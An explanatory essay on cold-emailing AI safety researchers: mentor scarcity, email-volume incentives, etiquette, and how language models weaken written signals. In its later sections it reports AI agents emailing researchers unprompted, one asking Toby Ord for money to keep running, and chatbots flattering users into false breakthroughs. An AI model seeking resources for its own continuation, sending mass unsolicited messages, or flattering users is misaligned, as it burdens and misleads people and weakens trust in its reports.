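MATS, a mentoring programme, had about 22 applicants for each mentor in summer 2026, and the average mentor took on just over one fellow. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships of all kinds in 2026. Many of them will also want time with senior researchers, and they will have better references than someone who has worked alone.

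Money alone wouldn't fix the shortage. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before supervision suffers. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who need little supervision, and they trust a reference from someone who has worked directly with the candidate more than credentials or publications. MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since it runs a mentoring programme and was asking for donations, but other research on hiring in the field suggests the same.

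Because mentors are scarce, finding one is extremely valuable to a newcomer, and an email takes almost no effort to send. Learners therefore have good reason to keep writing.

### What happens if everyone sends more?

Suppose 1,000 learners each send 20 emails, spread evenly over 200 alignment researchers (all these numbers are invented). Each researcher gets 100 emails. Reading and sorting them at two minutes each takes 3 hours 20 minutes. If the researcher offers a half-hour call to one sender in ten, the calls take another 5 hours, for a total of 8 hours 20 minutes. Most researchers could probably manage that once a year, but not every week.

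If researchers choose at random which learners to call, each email has a 10% chance of leading to a call, and a learner who sends 20 emails has an 88% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9^20).

If one learner sends 40 emails instead of 20, the researchers together spend only 40 more minutes reading, and the learner's chance of a call rises to 99%. But the other 999 learners have the same incentive. If they all send 40, each researcher gets 200 emails and needs 6 hours 40 minutes just to read them. A researcher who won't spend more than 8 hours 20 minutes in total then has time for three or four calls instead of ten, and the chance that an email leads to a call drops from 10% to about 1.7%.

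| Emails sent by everyone else | Emails sent by one learner | That learner's chance of a call |
|---|---|---|
| 20 each | 20 | 88% |
| 20 each | 40 | 99% |
| 40 each | 20 | 29% |
| 40 each | 40 | 49% |

A learner does better by sending 40 emails whatever the others do, but when everyone sends 40, each learner's chance of getting a call falls from 88% to 49%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone sent 50, reading the emails would take up all of the researchers' time and nobody would get a call.

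Real researchers would presumably protect themselves by reading fewer emails, which would leave them time for calls. If each opened only 100 of the 200 emails and still offered ten calls, learners would have an 87% chance of a call, almost the same as at the start, but they would have written twice as many emails.

The emails wouldn't be spread evenly, either. If half of the original 20,000 went to the 20 best-known researchers, each of them would get 500 emails, which would take nearly 17 hours to read. The other 180 researchers would each get about 56, which would take under two hours. A learner who writes to someone less famous also reduces the load on the best-known researchers.

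Asking for less would help even more. If each of the 100 emails contained a question the researcher could answer in a minute, reading and answering them all would take 5 hours, compared with 8 hours 20 minutes in the original example, and every learner would get 20 answers. A learner who wants a mentor may not be satisfied with 20 short answers, but they would at least have made contact with 20 people who might remember them.

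### How do researchers limit the load?

Sending a standard reply is the easiest way to refuse. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had referred people to MATS so often that he should put the advice prominently on his website. His website mentions it in the third paragraph. A standard reply saves him from writing a new refusal each time, and the learner at least knows they have been turned down, but they don't find out whether their project was any good.

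Some academics won't use standard replies. Louis, a supervisor in Henderson and colleagues' study, said "This is not a toothpaste factory!" and wrote a personal answer to everyone.

Redirecting people to a programme moves Nanda's mentoring there without reducing it much. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he has worked with about 60 MATS scholars. The time saved is mostly in selecting applicants. In summer 2026, when MATS first screened applications centrally, mentors had to review only a little over a third of them.

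Redirection does little for the great majority whom the programmes turn down. It also leaves out people who can't leave a job or family for several months, since MATS based its autumn 2026 round mainly in Berkeley and London. SPAR suits some of them better because it is remote and part-time. Programmes also take people only at fixed times. Applications for MATS's summer 2027 round open on 17 December 2026, and the round starts on 1 June. If MATS accepted a learner whom Nanda redirected in early December, they would still wait almost six months to start. The wait used to be longer for some, because MATS ran two rounds a year until it moved to three in 2026.

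Notices on web pages can save researchers from reading an email at all, if senders check the notices first. Korgul answers common questions on a web page and tells people not to expect a reply if their request is among them. Hadfield-Menell asks prospective doctoral students to fill in a form instead of emailing, partly because there is no reliably fair way to reply to individual emails. With a form, everyone answers the same questions and is harder to overlook. But the form doesn't suit self-taught learners who don't plan to do a doctorate, and the notice has no instructions for them.

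Sam Bowman's notice on *Advising and Admissions* is stricter. Bowman, an alignment researcher at New York University and Anthropic, generally can't advise Anthropic's job candidates before interviews, and refers people only after working with them directly for several months. That rules out practically every stranger. The policy is reasonable, because Anthropic would learn very little from a referral by someone who hardly knows the candidate. Bowman also wasn't recruiting students for 2023–24 or 2024–25 and suggested on the same page that they try colleagues, which shifts the emails to those colleagues.

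Notices go out of date, and learners may not be able to tell. Nanda's page still describes MATS as running twice a year.

On a *Mentoring* page, one AI researcher at Stanford asks senders to include a particular string of letters and numbers in their email to show that they read the notice. Anyone who has visited the page can do this in seconds, but someone sending the same text to 200 people probably won't. The test excludes careless senders but doesn't measure ability. A good learner who found the address in a paper would also fail it, and software can copy the string.

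Researchers can answer a common question once, in public. Richard Ngo wrote *AGI safety career advice* because people often asked him for it, and the post summarises the advice he gives most. Thousands of people can read a post like this without taking up more of its author's time. It is less useful to someone with unusual circumstances, such as a 50-year-old nurse who wants to work on alignment, and that person has the best reason to email a researcher.

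In an open call, a researcher advertises a project and asks for applicants. SPAR collects many of these calls in one place. The researcher can compare all the applicants at once, and learners know that the researcher wants to hear from them. Open calls save researchers less reading than a programme with central screening does, and they don't help learners who want to pursue their own ideas.

Universities have tried to organise this kind of contact, with mixed results. Some departments in Henderson and colleagues' study told supervisors to pass all enquiries to an administrator or programme director. Elise realised during the study that she had been ignoring this rule. The researchers concluded that formal systems may not be the best answer and recommended training supervisors instead. In the Times Higher Education article, they also suggested that departments keep an up-to-date list of which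 supervisors are open to enquiries. Alignment organisations could fairly easily do the same, which would spare both sides some pointless emails.

### Is it acceptable to write uninvited?

Some people object to cold messages however well the sender writes them. In the comments on *Guidelines for cold messaging people*, the community organiser's post with the eight rules, the critic who wanted questions posted publicly proposed a new first rule, "Don't." The critic made exceptions for people who invite messages in their profile or in a comment, and for sites where members expect messages, and considered writing to someone after an exchange of comments a judgement call.

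The organiser who wrote the rules, by contrast, expected more good than harm from knowing that a stranger with similar interests existed, but admitted that this might change as their time became more valuable. The organiser had put their email address on their homepage so that people could get in touch, and the stranger whose questions prompted the rules had probably found it there. The objector accepted that publishing an address is an invitation, and suggested that people also state there when they would like to hear from strangers.

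After that concession, the two sides disagreed mainly about people who have published no address. Others in the discussion thought most questions belong in public but some messages don't, such as an offer to pay someone for research or a note about typos in their post. The objector's comment had a net score of zero after eight votes and later went negative. One reader took this to mean that most people found the rule too strict, though eight votes are weak evidence.

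The strongest point in favour of public posts is that no particular person has to refuse. Elise's guilt and her excuse about having no space suggest that refusing can be uncomfortable, even when the reply takes little time to type. Defenders of cold email can answer that a clear message is easy to decline, because the recipient sees at once what the sender wants and can say no in a line or not reply. They are mostly right about a single email, but a researcher who receives 100 clear messages still has to read them.

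Public posts have their own drawbacks for beginners. A learner may not want a future employer to find their first confused question about probes, and few people want to discuss their savings or visa on a forum. The one person who knows the answer may never see the post.

For factual questions about published work, it makes sense to try a public forum or the code's issue tracker first and to email the researcher if nobody answers. Someone who publishes an address with no conditions can reasonably expect some mail from strangers, but if they add a notice, senders owe them the courtesy of following it. Researchers who print their address in a paper invite questions about that paper, though arguably not requests for career advice. A learner who guesses a researcher's address from the company's email format has not been invited to write.

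## What changes when language models write the emails?

In 2020, a detailed paragraph about a researcher's own paper suggested that the sender of a cold email was serious, even if the researcher learned nothing else from it. Reading a paper and writing sensibly about it took perhaps an hour. Someone writing to ten researchers could spend that long on each, but someone writing to 500 would need 500 hours, so mass mailers sent everybody the same text. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, and it works only while producing it takes insincere senders more effort than the likely gain is worth.

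A language model can write 500 detailed paragraphs about researchers' work in minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gets 100 emails a year from serious senders and 100 from mass mailers. Before language models, 80 of the serious emails and 5 of the mass-mailed ones discuss the researcher's work in detail, so a detailed email has a 94% chance of being serious (80 out of 85). Once all the mass mailers use a model, the chance falls to 44% (80 out of 180). If they also send three times as many emails, it falls to 21% (80 out of 380). The serious senders still spend an hour reading the researcher's work, but the detail in their emails no longer sets them apart.

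### Evidence from job and grant applications

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of language models on cold email. The closest evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short paid jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application engaged with the job description, and counted near-copies of a worker's other applications as untailored.

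Before ChatGPT, an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

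The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers filled about the same share of jobs as before, so each application's chance of success fell by more than half. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

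Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened on the same website in April 2023, when it gave paying members a button that writes a tailored application. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. It fell for applications written without the button too, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which. (Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT instead.)

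Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs and reviews. The correlation between these scores and whether a worker heard back rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the application explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

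Both studies cover one website, where employers had asked for applications, so their percentages don't apply to cold email. The loss could be larger for email, because a thoughtful email was probably a stronger signal than an application to begin with. Before ChatGPT, the median worker spent 42 seconds on an application, far less than it takes to read a paper.

Grant applications have also increased. The Research on Research Institute found that 12 funders received an average of 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. The share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, though some of that improvement may predate ChatGPT. The analysis doesn't measure cold email,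 and Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote it, say they can't yet tell how much of the change is due to AI.

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on written proposals and more on applicants' track records. If alignment researchers judge cold emails the same way, unaffiliated learners will suffer most because they have the shortest records.

### How recipients react

Some academics say they can recognise AI-written email and dislike it. In *Academic etiquette & service in the age of GenAI*, Harzing (2025), an emerita professor of management, describes requests that are at least twice as long as they used to be and full of praise for a "distinguished reputation", but with hardly any specifics. Harzing strongly suspects that ChatGPT wrote them. A polite refusal makes it worse, because it prompts another long message that repeats the refusal in flattering terms.

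*Advice for Prospective Research Students*, a faculty page at Indiana University, warns that AI has made it fairly easy to add a summary of a professor's work to a mass email, and that such emails are extremely unlikely to get an answer. The page still advises students to send a tailored email explaining their interest, but it doesn't describe how a professor would tell the two kinds of email apart.

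The investor Paul Graham, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), says he has never knowingly finished reading an email that an AI wrote and a person signed, because it feels like being lied to.

"Knowingly" matters here because recipients can only complain about the AI-written emails they recognise, and these accounts leave out the ones they answered happily. AI use doesn't seem to rule out success in grant applications, where reviewers must read the text. Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* reports that proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to win funding if they showed more signs of AI writing. This doesn't show that AI helped the applicants, since stronger ones may have used it more.

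The novelist Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, worries more about the harm to other senders. Sloan has received many more emails that look like the product of a single instruction to find 500 people and write each a customised promotion. These emails often mention the recipient's lesser-known work, and Sloan argues that they raise the "noise floor", making it harder for sincere people to get noticed. The Freelancer.com results fit this argument, since tailoring lost value even for people who hadn't used the button.

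Sloan does not object to cold email as long as it is either sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal. A learner could take the impersonal option by sending a plain two-line question with no praise, since it matters less who wrote an email the shorter and more factual it is.

### Breakthroughs that a chatbot has approved

Some senders believe they have made a discovery because a chatbot told them so. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe, according to a New York Times story that The Star reprinted as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

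Alignment is a common subject for these discoveries. Raemon, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers post, reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were describing an "emergent, recursive process" they had found while talking to a chatbot. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a 2025 post written in response, lists a new framework for AI alignment, often involving evolution or recursion, among the typical results.

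The post attributes this to chatbot training, which rewards replies that people like. Models are very good at inferring from a few words what a particular person would like. If someone writes as a serious researcher close to an answer, the model responds like an enthusiastic assistant, and the finished paper reads much the same whether the idea is good or worthless. Readers who have worked through dozens of worthless papers stop reading as soon as they recognise the style.

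A good idea can get lost this way. One person working alone on an AI-assisted theory wrote to several experts and got no reply. In a comment on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), this person guessed that the experts were swamped by similar-looking nonsense, and decided to submit the work for peer review, where somebody would have to evaluate it.

Researchers were getting mistaken claims of breakthroughs long before chatbots. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote a book on the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025), he says he used to receive about one claimed proof a month and then got seven in two weeks, including one with 41 follow-up emails. He doesn't blame AI for the increase, and he asks senders to have a model critically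 review their paper before they write to him.

One person answered in the comments that ChatGPT had reviewed their proof and found no logical errors, and that Coq, a program for checking proofs, had verified it. Another reader opened the code and found that the theorem named "P_not_equal_NP" stated only "True", which Coq accepts without any argument about P or NP. The person replied that the full version was stored elsewhere. A computer-checked proof is excellent evidence only if somebody has confirmed that the program checked the right statement.

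### Testing an idea before writing to anyone

The post by eggsyntax sets out a procedure for learners in this position. The learner uses a model that has never seen the idea, either through a new account or with memory and personalisation switched off. They give it a summary with the evidence and ask for a critical assessment, without revealing whose work it is. They should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. If it is unfavourable, they shouldn't take it back to the original chatbot, which may well explain the criticism away.

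Next, the learner turns the idea into a specific prediction that could fail. Suppose a chatbot has praised a learner's "recursive framework" for keeping AI honest. The learner might use the framework to predict that a small model trained in a certain way will give fewer false answers on a public test than the same model trained normally. The learner writes down the expected result and the planned analysis, registers both publicly, and then runs the experiment. If the framework leads to no such prediction, a researcher has very little to assess.

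Only then does eggsyntax recommend asking people for feedback, with the shortest possible write-up and links to the data.

A commenter objected that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and proposed asking whether the person knows the state of the art and has done the work to make the idea useful to other scientists. The objection is right about science in general, and it matters in alignment, where some work is purely conceptual. But eggsyntax replied that people misled by a chatbot would use any exception as an excuse to skip the test. Someone about to email a stranger should probably run an experiment if possible, because it gives the stranger something to check.

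Another commenter pointed out that an idea can be correct and new and still interest nobody. They suggested asking a model which field considers the problem worth solving, and what each expert in that field would say about the project. To check novelty, they recommended asking for earlier work on the same idea, since models too readily answer yes when asked whether an idea is new.

People disagree about how far to trust a model's criticism. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that learners can overcome flattery by making criticism the helpful response, for example by saying that a friend wrote the draft and wants brutal honesty. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* replies, in effect, that a critic who attacks everything is no more useful than one who praises everything. A learner can test this by planting a serious mistake in a copy of a sound recent paper, then giving the model both versions with the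 same instructions. If the two reviews are equally harsh, the learner shouldn't read much into a harsh review of their own work. This advice dates from 2025, and models have since become much better at finding errors, so the test is more likely to be worth running now.

### When the sender is an AI agent

Researchers now also get emails from AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. In February 2026, the philosopher Henry Shevlin received an email about his recent paper on AI consciousness from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. About a month later, Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, came forward as its creator, according to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*. Yue had written the agent in 306 lines of code, given it web access, a memory and a limited budget, and let it decide what to do. It also emailed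 a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind, neither of whom replied. Shevlin replied, but the agent couldn't read his answer, perhaps because of an error.

Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, drawing on a New York Times report, describes two similar cases. One agent offered to help the AI researcher Cameron Berg study whether models have experiences, and another asked Toby Ord of Oxford University for money to keep running. In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, the science writer Horgan (2026) describes an email from an agent that gave a detailed summary of a new dispute over a study he had written about in 2023 and offered him a short fact-checked brief for $30. The email read as though the agent knew him, and it impressed him.

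In December 2025, the nonprofit Sage instructed several AI agents in its AI Village experiment to perform random acts of kindness. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to well-known programmers, according to AI Village's account, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*. They disclosed that they were AI, and nobody seems to have told them whom to contact, but people had built them, paid for them and given them a way to send email. After complaints, the agents moved to schemes that people could opt into.

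A handful of anecdotes show that an email can engage closely with someone's work even when no person has read that work, but they can't show how much of researchers' email comes from agents. Shevlin expects such emails to become normal and says he may need an agent to filter them. A learner would then have to get past a program before reaching a person, much as many MATS applicants already do.

### Writing in a second language

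Models help people who know their subject but struggle to write in English. Cui and colleagues found that on Freelancer.com, the workers whose earlier applications had been the least tailored gained the most from a button that drafted applications with AI. Most users sent the draft with little or no editing. Workers were more likely to get the job when they spent longer than usual revising the draft, though they may also have put more effort into applying for jobs that suited them.

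Harzing, who isn't a native English speaker, would rather read an imperfect email than one polished by ChatGPT, and suggests using a grammar checker instead. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* similarly says that broken English now puts readers off less than recognisable AI prose. It accepts using a model to correct obvious errors but advises against using one to translate a whole text.

These are stated preferences, and recipients may be less tolerant in practice. Doubts about a sender's English are one possible reason American professors answered students with Chinese names less often. Nobody has randomly assigned researchers to receive the same request in either imperfect or AI-polished English. Until somebody does, a sensible compromise is to write a short draft unaided and ask a model to correct the errors without changing the style. Someone who can't write in English at all is still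 better off sending a short translated question than nothing.

### Which questions still need a person?

Models can now answer many questions that learners used to send to researchers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone entering a field without using them is making a mistake. He recommends giving a model the key papers and having it quiz the learner on them, which works better than reading its summaries. Learners can also ask a model what their research plan is missing, or ask one model to find flaws in another's answer.

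Marta, the engineer who was replicating a lie probe, could have had a coding agent search the appendix and the released code, then run the experiment both ways. But the agent couldn't have told her which version Daniel's team used, because the team never published that detail, so she still had to ask a person. A model can now answer general questions about how probes work, and a researcher who gets such a question may reasonably wonder why the sender didn't ask a model first.

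Unfortunately for learners, the questions that models answer best are often ones a researcher could have answered in under a minute, which were also the easiest way to start a conversation. The remaining requests tend to require more from the researcher, such as a view on whether the team would still want a result in six months. A model can guess at that from published papers, but the researcher knows what the team is planning. References and introductions also have to come from a person.

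Work samples are also losing some of their value as evidence, now that an agent can write the code and report for a replication. Daniel can still use Marta's result if it is correct, no matter how much of the work an agent did. But if he were considering mentoring her, he would want to know which parts she understood. He could ask her on a call why averaging over the tokens worked better than using the last one, and what she would try next.
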